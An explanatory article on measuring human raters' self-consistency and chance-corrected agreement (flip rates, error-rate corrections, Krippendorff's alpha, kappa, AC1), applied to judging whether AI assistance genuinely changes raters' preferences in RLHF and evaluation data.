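# Statistical methods for separating rater noise from genuine preference shift

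## What can make a human rating change

Human ratings are people's judgments of AI systems' output. A rating can be a score for one answer, a label such as "harmful", or a choice between two answers. Developers use these ratings to train and evaluate language models. People often disagree about the same answer, and one person may judge it differently on another day. Survey researchers, psychologists and statisticians have spent decades developing methods to separate the sources of this variation. These methods matter more now that AI systems help with the judging, because a rating that changes after such help might have changed without it.

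Here, a *rater* is anyone who labels, scores or compares items. An *item* is whatever a rater judges, such as a single answer or a pair of answers.

### Why raters get help from AI

Developers use ratings in training mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this procedure assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the true signal where they disagree. Testing relies on similar assumptions, since a developer who reports how often raters approve of a model's answers is treating those approvals as measurements.

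Raters struggle when answers are hard to check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Working alone, raters matched high-quality reference labels 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker that searched the web matched the labels 87.7% of the time, though it did worse than people on sentences where its confidence was low. It therefore makes sense to show raters the fact-checker's work. *AI assistance* can be anything an AI system shows a rater to help with the judgment, such as search results, quotations, reasoning, a suggested verdict or a confidence score.

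The larger purpose is scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers most want AI help in fields where expert human judgment is scarce or unreliable, yet they need human judgment in those same fields to know whether the AI is reliable. AI assistance eases this problem if it improves raters' judgment, but if it only leads them to repeat what the AI told them, developers learn nothing from their ratings.

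### The missing comparison

Suppose a rater prefers answer A, sees an AI recommendation for B, and then prefers B. We can't attribute the switch to the recommendation without knowing how often raters switch when they don't see one. This rate is called the *unassisted baseline*, and it is measured by having people judge the same items again with no AI assistance. In most studies that have measured it, it is not close to zero.

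Jain and colleagues reran their unassisted condition alongside the assisted ones because performance might vary with the time of day or week and raters might improve with practice. In a later wave, with a more practised pool, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Comparing assisted raters from the later wave with unassisted raters from the first would have overstated the AI's effect by more than seven percentage points.

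### Variation between raters and within one rater

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to agree. Two doctors who give identical patients different diagnoses are noisy, and so is one doctor whose diagnosis depends on the time of day. These two kinds of noise need to be measured separately. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a digest of the book in its authors' words, uses the term *level noise* when one judge is on average tougher than another, and *occasion noise* when the same judge treats the same case differently from one day to the next.

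A changed rating can be judged only against the variation in that rater's own answers. Raters may disagree with each other constantly while each repeats their own answers faithfully, or agree with each other while each is inconsistent over time. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), people scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and two of them scored 250 of the texts again four months later. The new scores correlated at 0.68 between the two raters, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with each rater's own earlier scores. This is partly because most of the 250 texts were selected for having a first score from one rater that was more than 50 points from the average of the others, so the set included many first scores that were unlikely to recur.

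Detecting noise requires more than one judgment, and even then a difference between two judgments may not be noise. An article in Social Science Space describes a fingerprint analyst who calls a print a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. The difference is noise if the analyst had only the print both times, but not if the analyst changed their mind after receiving extra information. Much of the difficulty with AI assistance lies in telling these two cases apart.

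### Causes that need no AI

*Response error* occurs when a recorded rating differs by chance from the rater's opinion at that moment, for example because of a slip of the mouse or a misread line. Ghafouri and colleagues found a likely instance in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations. An AI had only repeated the user's prompt, and the same rater scored this response 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. A score of 1 fits such an obvious failure, so the rater probably had not read carefully when giving the 47.

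Mood and order work differently, because they temporarily change how the rater sees the item. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers assigned at random to each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items received lower scores the later they appeared, and the best item received somewhat higher ones. The paper's explanation is that people hold back extreme scores until they have seen more of the items. Similarly, one of the Estonian raters reported feeling that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had begun to look for signs of objectivity.

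*Severity* is a rater's general tendency to score low or high across all items, and it can change during a session. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) added filmed performances to a practical exam for medical students, so that some examiners scored a given film early and others scored it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the films averaged 19.9 early and 18.6 late. The filmed performances were the same each time, so the examiners must have become harsher, although the full set of exam scores showed no such trend. A change in severity matters less when raters choose between two answers, because a harsh rater marks down both.

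A rater may also come to read the question differently. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who graded a language model's outputs using a tool called EvalGen. When grading named entities extracted from tweets, two participants had a rule that the entities must be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with even one entity that broke the rule, but after seeing more outputs they wanted the rule to mean that most of the entities were proper nouns. The paper calls this *criteria drift*, and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a newer scoring tool, still treats it as normal behaviour. One of the two participants also admitted to giving bad grades to outputs they did not think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so an unchanged rating does not prove that the rater's opinion is unchanged.

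*Drift* without the qualifier means a change over time, without AI assistance, in a rater's views or severity. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two people labelled examples as annoying or not. One of them found 5.6% of the items from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. There was no trend within either batch. The rater may have lost patience for good or just had a bad day, and two batches are too few to tell which. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it.

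### Causes that assistance can add

*Deference* means giving the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without holding that view oneself. Recchia and colleagues studied people who answered hard questions outside their expertise with help from a model they knew was usually but not always right. A person can do well at this by copying the model's answer whenever they don't know their own. This is a reasonable way to get questions right but a poor way to supervise the model, because the copied answers reflect only the model's judgment.

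Jain and colleagues tested for a related problem, over-reliance, by checking the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly. Raters who saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse on those sentences than raters with no help. This measure cannot distinguish raters who deferred to the AI from raters who were convinced by a bad argument.

The most welcome cause of a changed rating is a corrected fact. For example, a rater believes a sentence is true, reads a quotation from a reliable source that contradicts it, and marks it inaccurate. The new verdict is sincere, and the rater's standard, that answers should be accurate, hasn't changed. In the same experiments, raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on low-confidence sentences that the AI had judged correctly, with no loss on those it had judged wrongly. This looks more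 like learning than copying, partly because the display contained no verdict to copy.

A rater's preference has changed when they want something different from an answer, even though their factual beliefs about the answers being compared are the same. Suppose a rater has always favoured the shorter of two answers to medical questions, until an AI critique persuades them that patients need to hear about the uncertainties. Weeks later, with no critique on the screen, they choose the longer answer and can explain why.

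Real cases will often fall between corrected facts and changed preferences. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) notes, from a feasibility study of AI-supported peer review, that a detailed AI critique can influence which issues human supervisors attend to. A supervisor who now thinks about sample size may have learned something or may have started to care more about sample size, and might struggle to say which. The term *preference shift* covers any change in a rater's views, whether it comes from new facts or new values, but not a change in response error.

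### Whether there is a preference to change

All this assumes that the rater had an opinion to begin with. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse argued from repeated surveys that many people who answered questions about policy had no opinion on them and picked a reply more or less at random. Such replies, given out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, are called *non-attitudes*. Other researchers blamed the survey questions for the changes in people's answers.

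Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, collected evidence that people hide the lack of an opinion. In one national survey, 4.7% of people asked to place themselves between liberal and conservative said they did not know. When interviewers offered "don't know" as an option, 22.4% chose it. Smith also complained that no clear line divides a non-attitude from a weak or confused attitude, and proposed treating them as points on a continuum.

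Rating tasks for AI seldom let raters say they have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues report a rater who scored the same exchange, a polite offer of help in reply to "Hello", 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They class this as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. That is plausible, but it rests on a judgment about the content, since careless use of the slider could have produced the same three scores.

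A *constructed preference* is an opinion that a person forms on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. The classic evidence comes from gambling experiments. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes one in a Las Vegas casino, where one bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and the other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. People chose the two about equally often, but of those who chose the safer bet, 87% then asked a higher price for the riskier one. People paid more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when pricing. Economists who tried to discredit the finding reproduced it, though later experiments removed it with market trading, repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

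Neither answer in the casino was a slip, which is why "genuine preference" is contested. If a preference exists before anyone measures it, as body temperature does, then a rating error and a change in preference are separate events, and either can make a second rating differ from the first. If people construct their preferences while answering, as Slovic thinks they commonly do, an AI recommendation is one more influence on the preference, and the unassisted answer isn't obviously the real one. Small changes of wording can also influence it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites survey research in which answers depended on whether the question asked about *forbidding* cigarette advertisements or *allowing* them.

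Ghafouri and colleagues treat genuineness as a matter of degree. A preference is more likely to be genuine if it stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, predicts what the person chooses, and fits with their related attitudes. These tests are usable but have a known gap. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent while answering a different question from everyone else.

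### An invented experiment

The following experiment and its figures are invented. Forty raters each choose the better of two answers on the same 100 pairs, without help. Two weeks later they judge the same pairs again. A random half of them work unassisted again, and the other 20 see an AI recommendation beside each pair. The *flip rate*, the share of choices that differ between a rater's two rounds, is 18% in the unassisted group (360 of 2,000 repeated choices) and 26% in the assisted group (520 of 2,000).

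The eight extra points are hard to interpret, and even the 18% has more than one possible explanation. One is that every rater has a favourite in every pair and picks it 90% of the time, so the two rounds differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Another is that raters have no preference on 36% of the pairs and choose between the two options at random each time, but always give the same answer on the rest. Their answers would then differ on half of that 36%, which is also 18% of all pairs.

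Taking the nine-in-ten version as the starting point, quite different effects of the recommendation lead to the same result:

| Second round, with the recommendation on screen | Calculation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted raters miss their own favourite two times in ten instead of one | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 | 26% |
| Raters copy the AI on a quarter of the pairs, and on half of those it opposes their first choice | 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.5 | 26% |
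| Raters sincerely acquire the opposite favourite on one pair in eight, through new facts or new values | 0.875 × 0.18 + 0.125 × 0.82 | 26% |

Chance could also account for some of the gap. In a group of 20 raters, one rater who reversed every choice would add about four points to the group's rate. The gap could equally understate the AI's effect. If the recommendation also made raters read more carefully, ordinary flips would account for fewer than 18 of the 26 points, and the AI would account for more than eight.

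## How much raters contradict themselves without help

Researchers have to measure the unassisted baseline because they can't guess it from how a task looks. When raters choose between two options, the baseline is a flip rate, and under certain assumptions researchers can use it to infer how often raters make response errors.

### From flip rate to error rate

Suppose a rater prefers one answer in a pair and still prefers it in the second round. In each round the rater picks the other answer by mistake with probability *e*, and a mistake in one round doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in the other. The two recorded choices then differ only if the rater errs exactly once. Erring in the first round alone has probability *e*(1 − *e*), and so does erring in the second round alone, which gives:

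flip rate = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

Solving for the error rate gives:

*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2 × flip rate)) ÷ 2

For the 18% flip rate in the invented experiment, the square root is √0.64, or 0.8, so *e* = 0.10. The error rate is slightly more than half the flip rate because on 1% of the pairs the rater errs both times and looks consistent. The equation has another solution, *e* = 0.90, but that would mean raters usually pick the answer they like less.

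The formula assumes that raters don't remember their first answers, that their preferences don't drift, and that errors are equally likely on every item. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it even if it was a mistake, which makes flips rarer and the estimated error rate too low. The estimate is also too low when a rater misreads an ambiguous sentence the same way both times.

Drift has the opposite effect. If *e* is 0.10 and 5% of preferences reverse between rounds, the flip rate rises from 18% to 21.2%. The formula then gives an error rate of 12%, because it counts changes of mind as errors.

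Unequal error rates are harder to spot. Suppose raters never err on two-thirds of the pairs, which are easy, and err 30% of the time on the rest. Their average error rate is 10%, but only 14% of their choices flip, so the formula estimates the error rate at 7.6%. When mistakes cluster on a few hard pairs, raters more often make the same mistake twice, which produces no flip. Differences in error rate between raters lower the estimate in the same way.

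These biases can offset one another, so a plausible value of *e* is not evidence that the assumptions hold. If a rater has no preference between two answers, *e* has no meaning, because there is no preferred answer the rater could fail to choose.

### Repeated questions in choice surveys

Political scientists have used this formula to correct a popular kind of survey called a *conjoint experiment*. People choose between two profiles, such as two election candidates, whose attributes the researchers set at random. The task is much like comparing two AI answers, because each option usually has some advantages, and people have to weigh them.

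Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published conjoint studies with 3,289 new participants, each of whom took part in two. In each study, participants made five choices and then repeated the first with the two profiles' columns swapped. Even after the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, only 73.0% to 80.7% of participants, depending on the study, chose the same profile both times. The average was 77%, which implies an error rate of about 13%.

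The two choices were only moments apart, so preferences had little time to drift. Memory seems a greater concern over such a short gap, but none of the 9,472 people in the project's thirteen surveys reported noticing a repeated question. An earlier choice could still influence someone who doesn't recall making it.

In a separate survey, Clayton and colleagues left about a week between rounds and found 79.5% agreement, which is within the range for immediate repeats. This suggests that a week adds little drift, although the surveys differed in content. Over the same week, people repeated their answers to ordinary questions about party and policy 86.7% to 97.4% of the time, so they were more consistent about single issues than when they had to weigh several at once.

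The evidence is less clear on whether all choices are equally error-prone. The researchers tested this with 48 pairings of news articles on two samples of people. Agreement rates for the pairings correlated at only 0.23 between the samples, which could be chance, and the researchers concluded that reliability hardly depends on the content of the profiles being compared. However, the smaller sample had only about 50 people per pairing, so each of its agreement rates had a standard error of around six percentage points, enough to hide moderate differences. A pairing that is hard for one person may also be easy for another, and averaging over people would hide this. Differences between groups of people were reliable, with the groups' agreement rates correlating at 0.85 between the samples. Younger, male and non-white participants were often less consistent.

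Response errors also distort totals. If 80% of people prefer A, more A-supporters than B-supporters will pick the wrong option by mistake, and the recorded share for A will be too close to 50%. The correction is:

true share = (recorded share − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*)

Correcting for an error rate of 15% changes a recorded preference of 60% to 64%, and a recorded difference of seven points between two conditions to ten. The correction assumes that error rates are unrelated to which option people prefer. It can't identify which individual answers were mistakes.

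Groups may need separate corrections. When Clayton and colleagues estimated error rates separately for each subgroup in the eight studies, about 82% of the differences between subgroups grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction. AI assistance could create the same problem. If 80% of raters prefer A and assistance cuts their error rate from 20% to 10%, the recorded share for A rises from 68% to 74% even though nobody's preference has changed.

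### Retests of labels and AI answers

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, found that language researchers rarely report how well raters agree with themselves. They searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in September 2022 and found 56 that did, more than half of them on machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough detail to work out how much time passed between the first and repeat ratings, and most of the others had raters judge the same items again within a single session.

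Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest, in which crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then did so again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds gave the same label 74.2% of the time. Individual consistency ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless people can't account for the result. The retest probably overstates the inconsistency in an ordinary dataset, because the researchers picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed.

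*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the comparisons that developers use in RLHF. Participants compared two AI answers to queries they had once put to ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal information about them. After three days, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 51.

| Judgment | Gap | Same answer | Implied error rate |
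|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two profiles is better (Clayton and colleagues, eight studies) | Moments | 73.0–80.7% | 11–16% |
| Which of two profiles is better (Clayton and colleagues, separate survey) | About a week | 79.5% | 12% |
| Whether a text is offensive (Abercrombie and colleagues) | Two weeks | 74.4% | 15% |
| Whether an expression refers to something (Abercrombie and colleagues) | Two weeks | 80.5% | 11% |
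| Whether a text is positive, negative or objective (Abercrombie and colleagues) | Two weeks | 69.2% | – |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, or neither (Abercrombie and colleagues) | Two weeks | 72.6% | – |
| Which of two AI answers is better, ties allowed (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Three days | 68.0% | – |

The table gives no error rate for tasks with more than two options because the formula covers only two-way choices. The agreement figures include matches that would occur by chance, so many researchers report a chance-corrected coefficient instead.

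In the comparison of AI answers, a move from "A is better" to "about the same" counted as a disagreement, so some of the 24 mismatches may not be full reversals. Participants who had called one answer much better favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for those who had called it slightly better. We would expect this pattern if raters err most on close calls, contrary to the equal-error assumption. But with so few comparisons, the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance.

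Consistency also depends on what the rater has to decide. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries stayed much the same but many of the labels changed, even though the expert had devised the labelling scheme. A baseline from one task may therefore be a poor guide to another, even for the same rater and the same text.

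Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped self-agreement would help explain why raters disagree with each other. On their theory, an item is subjective if raters disagree but each sticks to their own answer, and ambiguous or difficult if they contradict themselves as well. Two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories didn't predict self-agreement or agreement between raters. The test was weak because on two of the four tasks the experts agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance.

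### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers paired scores that the same rater had given to similar prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. They argue that such ratings often don't reflect genuine preferences, and cite cases like the rater who gave the "Hello" exchange three very different scores.

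Neither percentage measures how often raters contradict themselves without help, because many of the pairs were not the same item shown twice. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, and only 44 of those 65 had both answers from the same model. A rater who scores different answers differently isn't contradicting themselves. The result also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check with a much larger pool of PRISM pairs and the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent.

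In PluriHarms, no rater saw the same prompt twice. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues consider one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. Across those four pairs, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The paper's appendix classes these cases as consistent, but the 240 includes them.

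The other three pairs ask for much the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the scores for them differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Raters as a group scored one version higher, at 79.6 on average against 64.7, so the wording itself seems to have affected them, and chance error is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

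The 15-point threshold is also low. Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as about one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts. If those shifts are normally distributed around zero, roughly a third will be at least that large, so many "inconsistent" pairs may reflect ordinary imprecision with a slider.

The 44 exact repeats are better evidence, but the researchers selected them because the scores differed. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. The share of non-attitudes among all ratings could be far smaller. The researchers classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but this was almost inevitable given their view that nobody has preferences about greetings.

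Removing inconsistent raters can change the training data. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the less consistent PluriHarms raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not seem to be noise that would average out.

This analysis measured consistency differently, without retests. For each rater, the researchers divided the variance of the scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. A rater can do badly on this measure without contradicting themselves. Suppose a strict rater scores every prompt about self-harm between 90 and 100, and harmless prompts near 0. The self-harm scores vary little compared with the rater's scores overall, so the rater looks consistent. A more lenient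 rater who spreads the same self-harm prompts between 30 and 80, according to severity, looks less consistent, even if they would give the same scores again.

Scores near the end of a scale have less room to vary, which may explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. The same crowding appears at the low end, where the pair of prompts with the most consistent scores was two innocuous questions about Goldman Sachs executives. Both prompts averaged 6.2, and 89% of raters scored them within 15 points of each other.

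The flipped verdicts have a similar problem. To show how filtering works with few raters, the researchers simulated panels of five and treated a score of 50 as the cut-off for harm. Panels of more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, but panels of less consistent raters also did so on 11. Almost any change of panel will flip some prompts that score near the cut-off, so filtering needs to be compared with removing half the raters at random.

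The exact repeats still show that some raters contradict themselves by enormous margins. Finding out how often this happens takes a planned retest.

### How to collect a baseline

The gap between rounds should be long enough for raters to forget their answers but short enough to limit drift. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies that varied the gap, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, raters became less consistent as the gap grew. Either fading memory or drift would produce this pattern, and separating them requires a design that allows preferences to change between sessions.

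Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, using a different session if possible, and, for research-grade work, waiting one to two weeks. But participants drop out over long gaps. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, 30 people began the first task and only 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. If careful raters are more likely to return, the baseline rate of self-contradiction will be too low. In an experiment on AI assistance, the assisted and unassisted groups need the same gap, or a difference in memory or drift could be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

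Raters also shouldn't know which items are repeats, because they may try to match their earlier answers. Conjoint profiles are easy to repeat unnoticed because they all look alike, but a memorable AI answer may need a longer gap. Swapping the positions of the two answers helps disguise a repeat and exposes anyone who always clicks the left-hand answer, since that rater will choose the other answer on every swapped repeat. Clayton and colleagues compared repeats with and without swapped positions and found the difference too small to matter for their corrections.

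Researchers should choose the repeated items at random from the full set, since choosing disputed items will inflate the flip rate. If they can't go back to their raters, they can sometimes estimate the baseline from existing data. Clayton and colleagues plotted how often people made the same choice in two tasks against the number of attributes that differed between the tasks, then extended the line to zero differences. The estimates came close to the direct measurements in all eight studies. The method needs items with a fixed list of attributes, which free-text AI answers don't have.

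Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Twenty repeated two-way choices are enough to raise suspicion about someone who answers at random, who would flip about ten of them, but too few to rank ordinary raters. If a rater's true flip rate is 18%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points, and an estimate from 100 repeats still has one of about four. In Ghafouri and colleagues' cost example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents a judgment, for a budget of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items gives 100 repeats per rater and adds $250.

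Some raters are more consistent than others, so the accuracy of a baseline for a whole group depends more on the number of raters than on the number of repeats from each. One repeat from each of 100 raters gives a better estimate of the group's consistency than 100 repeats from a single rater.

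## Krippendorff's alpha: agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement is hard to compare across tasks because some matches happen by luck. Someone answering at random would repeat half of their labels with two options and a third with three. In Abercrombie and colleagues' retest, raters repeated 74.4% of their labels when they had two options (offensive or not) and 69.2% when they had three (positive, negative or objective). If the raters used all the options equally often, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement over chance on the two-way task and 54% on the three-way task.

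Statisticians have proposed dozens of coefficients that correct agreement for chance, and alpha is one of the most widely used. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, the systematic classification of texts and broadcasts. It works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale and incomplete data.

### Building alpha from pairs of ratings

As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, explains, alpha compares two amounts of disagreement:

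alpha = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. With unordered categories, the difference is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when two ratings of the same item differ as much on average as two drawn at random, and negative when they differ more.

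Suppose two raters choose between A and B on ten items. Both pick A on four items and B on another four, and they disagree on the remaining two. Dₒ is therefore 0.20. The 20 ratings consist of ten As and ten Bs, so whichever letter we draw first, ten of the remaining 19 are the other letter. This makes Dₑ 10 ÷ 19, or 0.526, and alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.526, or 0.62.

If both raters instead pick A on eight items and again disagree on two, raw agreement is still 80% and Dₒ is still 0.20. The ratings now include 18 As and two Bs, so two ratings drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (18 ÷ 20) × (2 ÷ 19), or 0.189, and alpha falls to −0.06.

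### Ranks, scores and missing ratings

For other kinds of data, the formula stays the same but the difference function changes:

| Type of rating | Difference between two ratings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal (unordered categories) | 0 if they match, 1 if not | "Harmful" and "off-topic": 1 |
| Ordinal (ranks) | The number of ratings from one rank to the other, counting half of those at each end, squared | With 9 ratings at rank 1, 13 at rank 2 and 10 at rank 3, ranks 1 and 3 differ by (4.5 + 13 + 5)², or about 506 |
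| Interval (scores) | The gap between them, squared | Scores of 40 and 70: 900 |

The choice of distance function can change alpha a lot. In Krippendorff's main example, which has four raters and 12 items, alpha is 0.74 if the ratings are treated as nominal, 0.82 if ordinal and 0.85 if interval. The interval function squares the difference between two ratings, which gives large gaps a heavy weight. On a slider from 0 to 100, one 46-point gap adds about as much disagreement as 21 ten-point gaps, so a few careless scores can pull alpha down.

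A drawback of the ordinal function, as Gwet (2015) points out in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, is that the distances it assigns between ranks depend on the sample. If AI assistance leads raters to use the middle of a scale more often, the distance between the top and bottom ranks grows, even for two raters whose ratings haven't changed.

When some ratings are missing, researchers average the differences within each item and weight the item by its number of ratings. They drop any item with only one rating, because there is no second rating to compare it with. In Krippendorff's example, seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing and one more is the only rating of its item, which leaves 40. Missing ratings do no harm if they are missing at random. But if unassisted raters skip hard items that assisted raters answer, the two groups' alphas describe different sets of items.

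### How precise an alpha is

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty in alpha by *bootstrapping*, which means resampling the data many times. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) demonstrates this with five people who rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about an election. The scale ran from 0 (the challenger was a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner), and ordinal alpha was 0.76. Their program randomly draws as many pairs of ratings as there were in the original data, with replacement, then recalculates alpha, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results, from 0.71 to 0.81, is the confidence interval.

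Bootstrap confidence intervals for alpha can be too narrow. In simulations for *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), the bootstrap that Krippendorff recommended in 2016 produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 74% of the time. Hughes's software instead resampled whole items, keeping each item's ratings together. But *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) reports that this method also fails in small samples, especially if the software treats the expected disagreement, Dₑ, as fixed when it is an estimate. Hughes now recommends a jackknife, which estimates uncertainty from how much the result changes when parts of the data are left out.

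A single item can change alpha substantially in a small sample. The four raters gave four different answers on one of Krippendorff's 12 items, and removing that item raises nominal alpha from 0.74 to 0.86. Resampling items also ignores the uncertainty from which raters were recruited. When Gwet accounted for both sources of uncertainty in the same data, the standard error rose from 0.15 to 0.20. Experiments on AI assistance are usually meant to support conclusions about raters in general, so they need the larger standard error.

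### Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa, the best-known alternative, measures agreement between two raters on unordered categories. It differs from alpha mainly in how it defines chance agreement. Kappa calculates it from how often each rater uses each category, while alpha uses everyone's pooled ratings. Suppose two raters sort ten items into A or B. One picks A for eight items and the other for two, and they agree on two As and two Bs. Given how often each picks A, they would agree on 32% of items by chance, so their actual agreement of 40% gives a kappa of 0.12. The pooled ratings are half As and half Bs, which gives an alpha of −0.14.

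Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa can be higher when raters disagree systematically. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think the higher score is sometimes reasonable. If an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst both say "buy", their agreement is more convincing than that of two optimists. But they recommend alpha, or the closely related Scott's pi, for judging whether other raters would produce the same data. The choice matters less with many raters. In a study with 18, they found that alpha and a kappa-style variant never differed beyond the third decimal place.

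For interval data, alpha estimates an *intraclass correlation*:

variance between items ÷ (variance between items + error variance)

Krippendorff's alpha measures *reliability*, the share of variation in ratings that is not error. Feng and Zhao (2016) note in *Do Not Force Agreement* that it matches only one of several intraclass correlations, the one-way version. That version counts as error everything that makes two raters score an item differently, including severity and taste. For example, if one rater scores five items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a more generous rater scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, their scores correlate perfectly but alpha is 0.80. Other versions don't count constant differences in severity as error, so a paper that reports an intraclass correlation should specify which one it used.

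### When one category dominates

Two raters can agree on 80% of items and still have a negative alpha, which many researchers find absurd. Krippendorff argues in *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) that ratings with little variation contain little information about reliability. In the example where the raters agreed on A eight times, they never agreed on B, and their ratings would look much the same if both had a habit of clicking A.

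Artstein and Poesio defend alpha on similar grounds. They argue that reliable raters can tell categories apart, so when one category is rare, reliability depends on whether raters agree on which items belong to it. In such data, alpha is roughly the share of items one rater puts in the rare category that the other rater also puts there. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting documents, uses alpha because most of its text needs no redaction, so a labeller who marked everything as safe would still have high raw agreement.

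Critics reply that lack of information can't fully explain the problem. Feng and Zhao say it persists in samples that meet Krippendorff's own standard for adequate information. Adding items in the same proportions doesn't help either. With 80 agreed As and 20 disagreements, alpha is −0.11, lower than with ten items.

Gwet's remedy is a coefficient called AC1, which uses a different estimate of chance agreement. For two categories, it is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of ratings that are A. This is highest when raters use both categories equally. The idea is that raters guess more on hard items, and that an even split between categories is a sign of difficulty. AC1 avoids the negative result, but it can also give a high score to raters who aren't paying attention:

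| Two raters' choices | Raw agreement | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agreed A, 4 agreed B, 2 disagreements | 80% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 8 agreed A, 2 disagreements | 80% | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| Many items, with each rater picking A nine times in ten at random | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 |

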